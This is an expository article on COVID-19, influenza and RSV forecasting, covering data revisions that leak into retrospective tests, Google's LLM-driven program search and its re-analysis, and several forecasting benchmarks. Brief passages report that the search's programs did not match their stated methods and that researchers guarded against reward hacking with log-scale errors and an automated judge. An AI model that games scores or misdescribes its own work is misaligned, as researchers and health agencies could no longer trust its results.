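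Live forecasters can try to correct for missing reports. CDC publishes the percentage of hospitals reporting, which CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* defines as the share of active facilities that sent complete data for the week. If 80% have reported, dividing a reported count of 240 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 300. But the percentage doesn't account for hospital size. If the missing fifth are small hospitals with a tenth of the patients, the true figure is about 267, so the estimate is too high. A careful forecaster therefore also widens the intervals, which the WIS penalises. Developers who train and test a model on final data have no reason to widen its intervals for missing reports.

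### How Google's system searches for a forecasting program

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues described Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. ERA uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write and rewrite programs for tasks where a computer can score the result. COVID-19 forecasting was one of six scientific test cases.

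The language model receives a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, and writes a program in Python. ERA runs the program and computes its score. It then picks one of the programs written so far and gives its code and score to the language model, which writes a new version. The programs form a tree, in which each one branches off from the program it modified. ERA always picks the program $u$ with the highest value of

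$$\text{rank score}(u)+c\cdot\frac{1}{|T|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of programs in the tree, $V(u)$ is the number of visits to program $u$, $N$ is the total number of visits, and $c$ is a constant that the team set to 1. A program starts with one visit and gains another whenever ERA adds a descendant. The rank score favours programs that have done well, and the second term adds a bonus that is larger for programs with fewer visits. A program with one visit gets 5.5 times the bonus of a program with ten. Since ERA can pick any program in the tree, it can return to an older idea when the newest versions stop improving.

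Each COVID-19 search tried 2,000 programs, which took about 1.2 minutes each on ordinary processors. On a related influenza task with the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search reached a WIS of 93.1, compared with 106.6 for the best of many independent attempts. Both scores are on the validation data that guided the search, so they show that it optimises well but don't measure how accurately its programs forecast new weeks.

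### Six weeks to choose, then a test

In their COVID-19 study, Aygün and colleagues used weekly hospital admissions since August 2020 and population figures for 52 states and territories. They tested the system on the 2024/25 season with a rolling validation window. The first search scored its programs on six weekly forecasts, dated 5 October to 9 November 2024, and the winning program made the forecasts dated from 16 November. Two weeks later the window moved forward and a new search began, for 14 searches in all. The results labelled "Google Retrospective" therefore come from a succession of programs.

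Its mean WIS was 25.9, against 29.1 for the hub ensemble. For every week of the season, however, the programs used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged that they were ignoring possible differences from the data available on each forecast date, and they did not expect this to matter much. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, they attributed the better scores to superior accuracy "rather than statistical artifacts", based on plots for five states and territories.

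The validation schedule may contain a smaller leak of future data. A forecast dated 9 November covers the weeks ending 9, 16, 23 and 30 November, but a team preparing the next forecast, dated 16 November, would have had counts only up to 9 November. If the search scored all four horizons for every validation date, as the published schedule implies, six of the 24 combinations of date and horizon used outcomes that were not yet available.

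### What kinds of model did the search write?

Google Retrospective can't be counted as a success for deep networks, because Aygün and colleagues gave the search behind it no guidance on which method to use and do not classify the programs that won. They give more detail about side experiments in which they used ERA to copy eight hub models from short descriptions, combine those models in pairs, and implement ideas from two other AI tools.

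Experts then read the code. In their notes on the 28 combinations, they mention LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, for seven and a recurrent neural network for one. Others are autoregressions or use averages for the time of year, and for some the experts don't identify the method. Several combinations with a neural network as one parent ended up as boosted trees. The copies did include deep networks, such as a sequence-to-sequence model with attention.

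The strategies' names did not reliably describe their programs. One strategy, STGNN-AgACI, is named after a spatio-temporal graph neural network, but the program is an autoregressive model fitted with LightGBM, and the experts judged that it did not follow the instructions. Another was supposed to combine a graph network with three other kinds of model, but it used boosted trees in place of all four. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a commentary by a researcher who had submitted forecasts to the COVID-19 hub, nonetheless listed a spatio-temporal graph neural network among the system's inventions.

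Fourteen of about 50 side strategies beat the hub ensemble in a test on three forecast dates in April 2025. The best, which combined a model of disease transmission with averages for the time of year, had a WIS of 11.63, against 12.85 for the ensemble. Google Retrospective scored 14.39 on the same dates, 12% worse than the ensemble. With so many strategies and only three dates, chance must have helped some of the 14. They too had the corrected data.

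The September 2025 commentary praised the COVID-19 result but was cautious about it, because models that look strong on past data often fail in real time, when reports arrive late or not at all. No one published a measurement of this problem until almost a year later.

### Where the 11% came from

Johannes Bracher and Sebastian Funk measured this in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, after noticing two oddities in the published results. First, the forecast dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of the season's total difference in WIS between Google Retrospective (mean 49 on that date) and the ensemble (73). Holiday data are especially prone to revision. Second, in plots for Washington DC and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly started some distance from the last recorded count, as if the teams had been looking at different numbers.

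After the Google team shared its forecasts on request, Bracher and Funk first looked at the nine state-weeks, out of 1,430, in which later corrections changed the last available count by the most admissions. In those nine, Google Retrospective had a mean WIS of 88 and the ensemble had 189, a difference of 101 per state-week, or about 900 points in total. Over the whole season, the difference was 3.2 per state-week, or about 4,600 points in total. Fewer than 1% of the state-weeks therefore accounted for about 20% of Google Retrospective's advantage.

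Leaving out those nine would still only reduce the improvement from 11% to about 9%. The stronger evidence comes from sorting all the state-weeks by how much the last count changed. The relative WIS in this table takes the ensemble as the reference:

| Later change in the last available count | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS | Relative WIS, this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By percentage** | | | |
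| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| **By number of admissions** | | | |
| Up to 1 | 27% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 to 5 | 21% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 to 10 | 13% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 to 25 | 20% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Over 25 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.89 |

When later corrections barely changed the last count, Google Retrospective and the CDC ensemble had about the same error. When corrections changed it by more than a quarter, Google Retrospective had 31% less error. If its programs were better at forecasting, they should also have beaten the ensemble when both started from the same last count. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain, though they still call it impressive that an automated system matched the ensemble.

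"Virtually the entire gain" slightly overstates what the table shows. The rounded figures imply that the fifth of state-weeks with the largest revisions supplied about half of the gain when revisions are ranked by percentage, and about three quarters when they are ranked by number of admissions. Some of the rest comes from state-weeks whose last count changed by only 1% to 5%. The improvement there was 8%, which seems large for such a small correction. Corrections to earlier weeks, which the table leaves out, may have contributed.

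The state-weeks also differ in ways other than revisions. The relative scores in the first two rows imply that the ensemble's average WIS was only about a third as large in the first row as in the second. The least revised group must therefore contain many small states and quiet weeks, where a better model might have had less chance to stand out. Sorting by the number of admissions changed doesn't remove this problem, because small states also have the smallest corrections by that measure. But among the 61% of state-weeks with a change of at most ten admissions, Google Retrospective was only 2% ahead.

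The comparison may still favour Google's programs. Hub teams couldn't know in advance which counts would turn out to be right, so they may have widened their intervals even in weeks when no correction followed. The overlap in the validation schedule could also have helped the programs. Rerunning all 14 searches with the data available on each date would separate these effects, but Bracher and Funk only compared existing forecasts.

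They offered to link any reply from the Google team in their manuscript. The version of August 2026 links none.

### A real-time test the following season

The Google team had meanwhile entered a revised system in the hubs. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports on the system's real-time forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) during the 2025/26 season. These forecasts could not have used later corrections, which did not exist yet. CDC's own record confirms that the influenza forecasts were live, because *Consolidated Flu Forecasts Incident Hospitalization 2026 01 24* (2026) and *Consolidated Flu Forecasts Incident Hospitalization 2026 05 30* (2026) both list a Google model called FluEns.

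According to Martinson and colleagues, the system "consistently matched or outperformed" the hub ensembles. Bracher and Funk add that it topped the leader boards for all three diseases. It could have done so by narrow margins, and "matched" suggests that at least some were small. Even so, this is much better evidence than the 2024/25 study, because the system's forecasts were made with the same reports missing as everyone else's.

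The result doesn't contradict the re-analysis, which examined the source of one season's gain and didn't show that the method could not win. The system had also changed. In 2024/25 it selected one program based on six weeks of scores, and a program that scores well over six weeks may not do so over the next three. In 2025/26 it combined several programs of different types into an ensemble. If single programs could roughly match the hub ensemble, as the least revised state-weeks suggest, averaging several of them might well have been enough to beat it. Performance also varies from year to year, as Hines and colleagues found for influenza.

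The RSV ensemble may have been easier to beat than the influenza ensemble, which drew on dozens of models. CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) notes that single models can outperform an ensemble, especially one with few members, and CDC displays ensembles with as few as two. On the other hand, the programs had little past RSV data to learn from.

In retrospective experiments, Martinson and colleagues also found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing the task better. They added an automated judge to the system to check whether each program follows the theory it is supposed to implement. Such a check might have caught the supposed graph network that was actually a set of boosted trees.

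The 2025/26 season is less informative about how deep networks compare with simpler methods. Martinson and colleagues say the ensemble's members use diverse methods, so its success is further evidence for combining models and for automated search, but it doesn't show that neural networks were responsible.

### How much would corrections matter elsewhere?

The 11% applies to one system, one target and one season. The effect should be larger where more reports arrive after the forecast deadline. A new model run on final data gets the whole benefit of the corrections when it is compared with archived hub forecasts, which were made without them. If both models are run on the same final data, both benefit, perhaps unequally.

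*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) presents Influpaint, a deep network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. It treats an influenza season across the states as a picture and forecasts by filling in the part that has not happened yet. In a retrospective test on two seasons, its accuracy was comparable to that of leading ensembles in CDC's influenza hub. But Influpaint received final data and the hub models did not, which the paper acknowledges biases the comparison. If corrections helped Influpaint as much as they helped Google Retrospective, it would have been clearly less accurate than those ensembles in real time. The paper reports Influpaint's live performance separately, and CDC's lists for 2025/26 include the model.

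The most direct way to measure the effect is to run one model twice, first on the data available each week and then on the complete series. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) made this kind of comparison for COVID-19, influenza and RSV. Its two models forecast cases up to 28 days ahead every week from May to October 2025. The live results held up reasonably well against a later analysis of the full season. So corrections do not always ruin a forecast, at least in a country with a different reporting system.

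Economists have measured a similar effect in financial markets. *Forecasting through the Rear-View Mirror* (2014) found that a sizeable share of the apparent power of economic statistics to predict returns on US government bonds came from data revisions. This was partly because bond prices already reflected information that the official statistics included only after revision.

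## What happens when all methods face the same benchmark?

A shared benchmark prevents many of the unfair choices described so far, because its organisers fix the data, horizons and scores for every method. Three large epidemic benchmarks appeared in 2026, and their main results conflict. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) found in *SPATIALEPIBENCH* that most neural networks did worse than a forecast that repeats the last value. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) got the most reliable results in *IDOBE* from feed-forward networks, which pass their inputs through layers without an LSTM's memory or a transformer's attention. In *EpiCastBench*, two pretrained forecasting models performed best, and the last-value forecast had the highest typical error.

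| | Lyu and colleagues | Adiga and colleagues | *EpiCastBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 11 datasets, ten from the COVID-19 era | 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases | 40 datasets, 21 on COVID-19 |
| Models | 11 spatial networks, a linear model, ARIMA, last value | Nine networks, ARIMA, exponential smoothing | Nine networks trained from scratch, two pretrained models, two tree ensembles, a linear model, last value |
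| Horizons | 1–28 days or 1–4 weeks | 1–4 weeks | 7–30 days, 4–12 weeks or 6–24 months |
| Training data | Latest 100 observations | Other outbreaks (networks) or the outbreak so far (statistical models) | The dataset's own history |

### Spatial networks against the last value

Ten of Lyu and colleagues' 11 datasets cover the COVID-19 era. They include cases in the United States, Canada and Australia, test positivity, hospital admissions, doctor visits and respiratory deaths. The eleventh covers influenza-like illness in the United States up to 2019. The 11 spatial methods receive a map of which states or provinces share a border. Eight are general designs, many built for road traffic, and three (EpiGNN, Cola-GNN and EARTH) are designed for epidemics. The single-series baselines are the last value, ARIMA, and DLinear, which is a linear model that treats the moving average of its input separately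 from the remainder.

At each forecast origin, a model uses the latest 12 observations to predict one later value. Lyu and colleagues retrain the model from scratch every eight steps on the latest 100 observations, using 80% for fitting and 20% for validation.

Every method beat a forecast that repeats the last observed value in fewer than half of its forecasts, and almost all had a higher RMSE. Even during outbreaks, when a forecast of no change should fail, all but two methods did significantly worse than that forecast, with up to 12% more error.

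Supplementary tests give exact scores. The first two rows are for forecasts seven days ahead, and scores are comparable only within a row:

| Data | Last value | Best other single-series baseline | Best spatial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cases, 51 states and DC areas | 0.792 | 0.812 (DLinear) | 0.859 (EpiGNN) |
| US cases, 295 hospital referral regions | 0.808 | 0.808 (DLinear) | 0.845 (STGCN) |
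| Italian cases, 20 regions | 0.646 | 0.656 (ARIMA) | 0.919 (STGCN) |
| US hospitalisation rates for RSV | 0.988 | 0.895 (DLinear) | 0.753 (STGCN) |

In Italy, the best network had 42% more error than a forecast that repeats the last observed value, but for RSV it had 24% less, so the networks do not always do worse.

The share of forecasts won is a harsh measure for sparse data. If a region reports zero cases on both the forecast origin and the target date, a forecast that repeats the last value is exactly right and no model can beat it. RMSE does not have this problem. Zeros make up 52% of the Australian observations and 38% of the Canadian ones, but they are rare in the hospital data.

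### Three ways the networks failed

The networks predicted too few cases during outbreaks and slightly too many at other times. During a month-long wave in Missouri around New Year, for example, several methods forecast only small increases and others detected the wave when it was nearly over. A forecast that repeats the last observed value is also too low when cases are rising, so a model that does worse has often predicted an even lower number.

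The ARIMA baseline shows how this can happen. Lyu and colleagues fixed its order at (1,0,0), which means one past value and no differencing. With a constant, as is usual, its forecast is

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\mu+\phi^h(y_t-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average. Suppose the average is 100, the latest count is 300 and $\phi$ is 0.95. The forecast is 240 for seven days ahead and 148 for 28 days ahead. The model expects every wave to start fading at once. A network trained on 100 days with one small wave may learn a similar pull towards the average.

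Zeros and extreme values caused further losses. When Lyu and colleagues left them out of the scoring, many methods' errors fell by 10% to 25%. On US cases, the best version of each method then beat the last value at nearly every horizon. Some of the excluded days are reporting artefacts, such as a weekend without reports and the large backlog that follows. But the filter removes anything far outside the middle half of the data. It would flag about 0.7% of values from a bell curve, but it flags 11% of US case counts. Some of those are probably the peaks of real waves, which hospitals most need to anticipate.

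The third failure was in using geography to improve forecasts. Lyu and colleagues gave an AI program called TusoAI 24 hours to improve a simple graph network, with instructions to use the spatial relationships between places. It tried more than 250 ways of representing neighbours, using the influenza data to choose among them. The resulting model was more accurate than repeating the last value on six of the 11 datasets. When the researchers removed its spatial components, the model kept much of the improvement, and its accuracy often rose.

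Information from other regions can still improve forecasts. *Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring* tested compartmental models on ten years of influenza-like illness in Europe. Models that linked regions consistently outperformed models of isolated regions in forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The linked models simulate transmission between regions, whereas the networks in the benchmark have to learn it from a list of shared borders.

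### Could better settings have rescued them?

Lyu and colleagues tried several additions based on knowledge of epidemics. One corrects for the day of the week or the time of year, another ignores zeros and outliers during training, and others make the network behave more like a compartmental model. Adding one without testing it hurt accuracy more often than it helped. Choosing the best combination for each method and dataset cut RMSE by 9% on average. Many methods still did worse than repeating the last observed value, even though this choice assumes that a forecaster would have known the best combination in advance.

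The short training history is a more serious concern. For a forecast 28 days ahead, 100 days of data contain at most 61 complete examples per region, because each needs 12 days of input and an outcome 28 days later. The examples overlap heavily and may cover only one wave. The researchers also chose each model's settings on the first training window, which for US cases was the start of the pandemic, and kept them afterward.

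They repeated the test on five datasets with 200 observations:

| Data | Best method with either history | RMSE, 100 observations | RMSE, 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cases | DLinear | 0.914 | 0.818 |
| US influenza-like illness | STGCN | 0.824 | 0.811 |
| US COVID-19 admissions | ARIMA | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Italian cases | Last value | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| RSV hospitalisation rates | TusoAI's model without the map | 0.687 | 0.711 |

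The same method led each time, and for COVID-19 admissions it was the ARIMA model with one past value. But the table gives only the leaders' scores, so it doesn't show how much the losing networks gained. For daily data, 200 observations cover less than seven months. The benchmark is good evidence against training these networks on a short recent window, but weaker evidence about networks that learn from several years of waves. It also includes no tree ensembles or exponential smoothing.

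### More than 10,000 separate outbreaks

Adiga and colleagues tested how well models forecast a new outbreak with little history. They smoothed weekly series from 248 locations, split them at the low points between waves, and kept the segments that lasted 8 to 52 weeks. Most of the resulting outbreaks are of polio, measles, scarlet fever, smallpox or diphtheria, while 1,454 (13%) are of COVID-19.

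ARIMA and exponential smoothing used only data from the outbreak they were forecasting, starting with its first eight weeks. The networks were trained on 60% of the outbreaks, tuned on 20%, and tested on the remaining 20%. The table shows eight of the 11 models. Normalised WIS is the WIS divided by the observed value, and lower is better for both measures.

| Model | Normalised WIS, week 1 | Normalised WIS, week 4 | MAPE, week 1 | MAPE, week 4 |
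|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.0 | 9.1 | 67.1% | 166.2% |
| Exponential smoothing | 4.1 | 7.4 | 56.1% | 99.9% |
| Plain feed-forward network | 3.4 | 3.5 | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| N-BEATS (feed-forward) | 2.7 | 4.3 | 51.5% | 81.9% |
| N-HiTS (feed-forward) | 2.8 | 3.8 | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 2.7 | 3.9 | 49.5% | 72.8% |
| Informer (transformer) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 87.3% | 92.1% |
| LSTM | 4.5 | 5.4 | 68.2% | 82.1% |

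The feed-forward networks did well both before and after the peak, which is why Adiga and colleagues call them the most robust. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which combines attention with an LSTM, was about as accurate overall. Exponential smoothing was slightly more accurate before the peak, and it beat the LSTM one week ahead on both measures in the table. It also had the lowest normalised squared error over the four weeks combined, 1.3 against 1.4 to 2.5 for the networks.

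The networks had advantages beyond their design. They were trained on thousands of outbreaks, while each statistical model was fitted to as few as eight observations. The researchers had also used the whole series to find where each outbreak ended, so every curve in the collection falls again within about a year, and training could fit the networks to this pattern. A forecaster in the middle of a wave does not know that cases will fall within that time. This may help explain why the plain feed-forward network was almost as accurate four weeks ahead as one week ahead.

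The split by outbreak also allows leakage between neighbouring regions that have the same wave at the same time. Consecutive outbreaks in one place even share eight weeks of data, because Adiga and colleagues added four weeks to both ends of each segment. If a place had outbreaks both before and after a given one, the chance that at least one of those two is in the training set is 84%.

The probabilistic scores also need caution. In the standard WIS, each interval's weight cancels a factor of $2/\alpha$ in the penalty for how far an observation falls outside the interval. The paper's printed formula leaves that factor in, which would make a miss count 100 times as heavily for a 98% interval. This may be only a misprint, but the scores look high. The transformer's normalised WIS of 2.7 means its average score was 2.7 times the observed count, while its median forecasts were off by about half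 the count. If the code used the printed formula, it would have heavily penalised models with narrow intervals, perhaps including ARIMA fitted to a few weeks of data.

There is no last-value forecast among the 11 models, so the benchmark cannot show whether any of them beat it.

### Forty datasets and two pretrained models

*EpiCastBench* has the widest range of methods. Its datasets contain between 60 and 2,088 observations, and each model receives 24 observations at a time. This table gives average ranks over the 40 datasets at the shortest horizon, which is seven days, four weeks or six months depending on the data:

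| Model | Type | Average rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 2.04 |
| TimesFM | Pretrained | 2.43 |
| KAN | Network with learned activation functions | 5.66 |
| Random forest | Tree ensemble | 6.04 |
| XGBoost | Tree ensemble | 6.28 |
| DLinear | Linear | 8.79 |
| LSTM | Deep sequence model | 9.35 |
| Transformer | Deep sequence model | 10.22 |
| "Naive" | Described as last value | 10.29 |
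| N-BEATS | Feed-forward network | 11.83 |

The ranks use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's mean absolute error by the average change between consecutive observations in the training data. One of the pretrained models had the lowest or joint lowest MASE on 18 of the 21 COVID-19 datasets, all except Chile, Japan and the European Union. On 14 datasets the random forest beat the LSTM, and on 16 it beat the transformer trained from scratch.

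These results favour pretrained models, but they don't show that the other networks are inherently poor, because the researchers trained each network for 50 passes through the data with one random seed and otherwise default settings. The benchmark also omits ARIMA and exponential smoothing, the classical methods that most COVID-19 papers use for comparison. It has no multi-model ensemble either, although *Chronos-2* (2026) separately compares the Chronos-2 model with a European hub's ensemble.

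N-BEATS had the worst average rank in this benchmark, but it was among the best models for one-week forecasts in Adiga and colleagues' benchmark. Adiga and colleagues tuned its settings and trained it on thousands of outbreaks, whereas here it had default settings and was trained on one dataset at a time. It is therefore hard to predict how accurate a network will be without knowing how it was trained.

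### Why does the last value win in one benchmark and lose in another?

The "Naive" method in *EpiCastBench* may not simply repeat the last count available when the forecast was made. For the Czech Republic, its RMSE at seven days was 217 cases, while 11 of the other 14 models were off by about one or two. If the latest count had been some 200 cases too high as a forecast, those models probably wouldn't all have come so close using the same data. In Belgium, "Naive" had an RMSE of 291, while most models were below 15.

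The transformer trained from scratch had errors of 221 and 293 in the two countries, almost the same as "Naive". A forecast near the long-run average would produce this pattern, since the average includes the large waves of earlier years, and so would a value taken from a much earlier date. The paper describes "Naive" as relying on the last observation, but only the paper's code could show whether it does. Without that check, the large errors of "Naive" are weak evidence against last-value forecasts.

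Even with a correct baseline, the two benchmarks could disagree for several reasons.

Lyu and colleagues test at many forecast origins through rising, falling and quiet periods. *EpiCastBench* describes its test as both fixed-origin and rolling-window, and its error formulas cover a single block of dates after the training data. If it used one origin, each COVID-19 dataset has only one test period at the shortest horizon, lasting seven days for the 19 daily datasets and four weeks for the two weekly ones. Many of those periods were quiet. On seven of the 21 datasets, Chronos-2's error was less than a tenth of the average change between consecutive observations in the training data. A true last-value forecast should do well in such periods.

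If a test uses only one forecast origin, the baseline's score depends on the day of the week on which the data end. The region in the earlier example reports 120 cases on each weekday and 50 on each weekend day. A last-value forecast for the next seven days has an average error of 20 cases if the data end on a Friday and 50 if they end on a Sunday. Testing at many origins averages out this effect.

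The forecast horizon also matters, because a forecast that repeats the last value uses the right day of the week when it looks exactly seven days ahead. In Lyu and colleagues' test on US cases, this forecast had a lower error than DLinear at that horizon (0.792 versus 0.812). In their other summaries, which appear to cover all horizons, DLinear had the lower error (0.914 versus 1.03). Four of their nine daily datasets are also smoothed, which removes much of the weekday pattern and makes neighbouring values more alike.

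Repeating the last observed value becomes less useful as a forecast as the horizon grows. In Lyu and colleagues' main test on influenza-like illness, every method did worse than this baseline one week ahead, but some slightly beat it at four weeks. *EpiCastBench* includes forecasts up to 12 weeks ahead for weekly data and 24 months ahead for monthly data.

In Lyu and colleagues' main test, each model is trained on 100 observations. The Czech and Italian series in *EpiCastBench* each have 1,542 days, and the pretrained models have also been trained on many other series.

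Average rank gives a tiny difference between methods in a quiet week the same weight as a large one in a surge, while RMSE gives the surge more weight. MASE can become extremely large when a region's training data hardly change. On one Canadian dataset, N-BEATS had a MASE of 1,112 and Chronos-2 had 2.4.

**The disease.** Lyu and colleagues also report average errors relative to the last value, where a number below 1 is better:

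| Data | Single-series methods | Spatial networks |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 era, 12 datasets | 1.16 | 1.82 |
| Influenza-like illness | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| RSV | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Influenza and RSV usually return every winter, so a model can learn when cases tend to rise. For influenza-like illness, repeating the value from 52 weeks earlier gave an RMSE of 0.82, about the same as the best network's 0.824, while repeating the last value gave 1.08. For respiratory deaths in the pandemic years, the same seasonal rule gave an RMSE of 1.09, much worse than the 0.58 from repeating the last value. Nineteen of the 40 datasets in *EpiCastBench* cover diseases other than COVID-19, and some of those are seasonal.

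The two benchmarks' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Deep networks trained from scratch on one dataset did poorly in both. Lyu and colleagues did not test pretrained models or tree ensembles, which performed best in *EpiCastBench*.

### The national influenza series

Many papers on general-purpose transformers include one epidemic dataset, a weekly national series of influenza-like illness in the United States. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, trace the usual test on this dataset to the network TimesNet. In this test, a model receives 36 weeks of data and forecasts the next 24, 36, 48 or 60. PatchTST, iTransformer and Time-LLM, three prominent later models, follow the same procedure.

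Public health agencies usually need forecasts for the next few weeks. If a paper averages the error over 60 weeks, the first four make up only 7% of the score, so a model could rank first even if it is poor at the forecasts that hospitals use.

Long horizons also leave few independent tests. A four-year test period has 208 weeks, so starting a 60-week forecast every week gives 149 forecasts, but at most three of them don't overlap. The same period fits 52 four-week forecasts that don't overlap. A model's lead across the 149 forecasts may therefore reflect how well it fitted three or four winters.

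The model's 36-week input is also too short to include the same week of the previous year when it forecasts up to 16 weeks ahead. The model can learn the seasonal pattern during training, but a simple rule that repeats last year's value uses more relevant information. A paper that omits that rule can't show that its transformer has learned more than the usual timing of winter influenza.

Jafari and colleagues add that a national series hides differences between regions and that these tests do not account for later data revisions. Papers that claim to use the same settings also report different scores and rankings for the same models, so small improvements are hard to trust.

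Their own test uses ten US regions, horizons of one to four weeks, and the version of each series available on the forecast date. A combination of several pretrained models, which the team had developed earlier, did best on influenza-like illness. All 17 models compared are deep networks, so the study can't show whether repeating the last value or last year's value would have beaten them.

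## Under what conditions does a deep network do better?

The networks in these benchmarks were trained on very different amounts of data. Those trained on thousands of outbreaks did fairly well, while most of those trained on the latest 100 observations were less accurate than a forecast of no change. The benchmarks also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove that the amount of data was the reason. Studies that change one condition and keep the rest fixed are better evidence.

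### More countries and more years

In Komodromos and colleagues' study of Cyprus, training on 46 European countries lowered the errors of both XGBoost and a transformer. The table compares the two models with simple methods, using the mean absolute percentage error over the next seven days:

| Method | Training data | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | – | 32.0 | 32.0 | 39.3 |
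| Average of the last seven days | – | 35.4 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| ARIMA | Cyprus | 31.2 | 27.6 | 30.9 |
| XGBoost | Cyprus | 27.4 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| XGBoost | 46 countries | 24.5 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
| Transformer | Cyprus | 32.4 | 28.7 | 30.5 |
| Transformer | 46 countries | 24.1 | 19.6 | 21.4 |

The transformer lost to the best simple method in every period with data from Cyprus alone, but beat it in every period, by 11% to 23%, with the pooled data. If the paper had used the last value as its only baseline, the transformer's lead in the second and third periods would have looked much larger, at 39% and 46%.

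Pooling data across countries helped the transformer more than XGBoost, cutting its error by 26% to 32%, compared with 11% to 24%. But this only brought it level with XGBoost, which was slightly ahead in two periods. The transformer's 0.4-point lead in the first period was much smaller than the 3.8-point standard deviation between its training runs. The pooled transformer clearly beat ARIMA, but ARIMA had only Cyprus's data, while XGBoost was trained on the same countries as the transformer.

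Training on a longer history can also help. Jafari and colleagues trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer on either three or 20 years of influenza-like illness data. The longer history cut its mean squared error over four weeks by 27%, from 0.583 to 0.428. The gain came entirely from forecasts two to four weeks ahead, while the error one week ahead rose from 0.077 to 0.099.

With little data, a smaller network may be the better choice. With only about three years of data on influenza admissions, the best of the networks that used no other series was an LSTM with a few memory units. Its squared error was 24% lower than iTransformer's and 27% lower than PatchTST's.

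### Millions of simulated epidemics

Real epidemics are rare, but researchers can simulate as many as they need to train a network. *Mantis* (Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained entirely on simulations. A compartmental simulator draws random values for features such as how easily a disease spreads, how quickly immunity fades and when transmission changes. Underreporting and delays are then added to imitate surveillance data. The network, which combines a transformer with convolutional layers, was trained on more than 400 million simulated days and then forecast real diseases without further training.

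These are its scores for weekly COVID-19 deaths in US states, relative to the last-value baseline:

| Model | Relative absolute error | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Hub ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| ARIMA with seasonal terms | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| LSTM, retrained at each forecast | 1.37 | 1.54 |

Mantis, a large network trained on simulations, was about as accurate as the hub ensemble and the best compartmental model. When Dudley and colleagues trained the same network only on real COVID-19 data, its absolute error was 262% higher than Mantis's, which implies more than twice the error of repeating the last value. An LSTM with about 200 times fewer weights, trained on the same simulations, had 89% more error than Mantis, so it was also less accurate than repeating the last value. A large network therefore did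 well only with a huge number of examples, and those examples did little to help a small network. Dudley and colleagues did not train boosted trees on the simulations, so it is unknown whether trees would have gained as much.

The comparison is retrospective, though Dudley and colleagues say they used the data available at the time where they could. The hub models' scores match those in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation to two decimals, so the near-tie is meaningful only if Mantis was scored on the same weeks and states.

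The ordinary LSTM did worse than repeating the last observed value on five of the seven forecasting tasks in the study, and did better only on scarlet fever and hepatitis B. Hepatitis B counts fluctuate around a stable level, and the large network had no clear advantage there, since its weighted interval score (WIS) equalled that of seasonal ARIMA.

### Data from connected states

Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting*, tested whether admissions in other states help an LSTM. Their spatial input for state $i$ on day $t$ is a weighted average of admission rates elsewhere:

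$$\text{SPH}_{i,t}=\sum_j r_{j,t}\,\frac{S_{ij}}{\sum_h S_{ih}}$$

Here $r_{j,t}$ is the number of admissions per 10,000 people in state $j$, and $S_{ij}$ measures how strongly Facebook friendships connect states $i$ and $j$. If a state has 70% of its weight on a state with a rate of 2 and 30% on a state with a rate of 1, the input is 1.7.

The final forecast is the median of 15 LSTMs, retrained for each forecast date on the latest 15 months of data. The table gives average errors over 28 days, in daily admissions per state:

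| Model | Delta, absolute error | Delta, WIS | Omicron, absolute error | Omicron, WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with the spatial input | 44.1 | 29.3 | 65.7 | 45.2 |
| Hub ensemble | 50.1 | 33.0 | 108.1 | 71.3 |
| Hub baseline | 57.2 | 38.0 | 132.3 | 89.1 |

The LSTM's WIS was 11% below the ensemble's in the Delta wave and 37% below it in the Omicron wave. The spatial input accounts for only part of this advantage. Without it, the LSTM's absolute error in the Omicron wave was 78.7, still 27% below the ensemble's. Adding a similar input based on cases in other states raised the error to 127.3, above the ensemble's. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the changed relationship between infections and admissions during Omicron, when many people also tested at home.

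These forecasts are retrospective as well. Wang and colleagues trained on data up to each forecast date, but they don't mention using archived versions of the series. Later corrections to the data explained nearly all of Google's 11% gain. They could plausibly explain a gain of that size in the Delta wave, but probably not all of the 37%.

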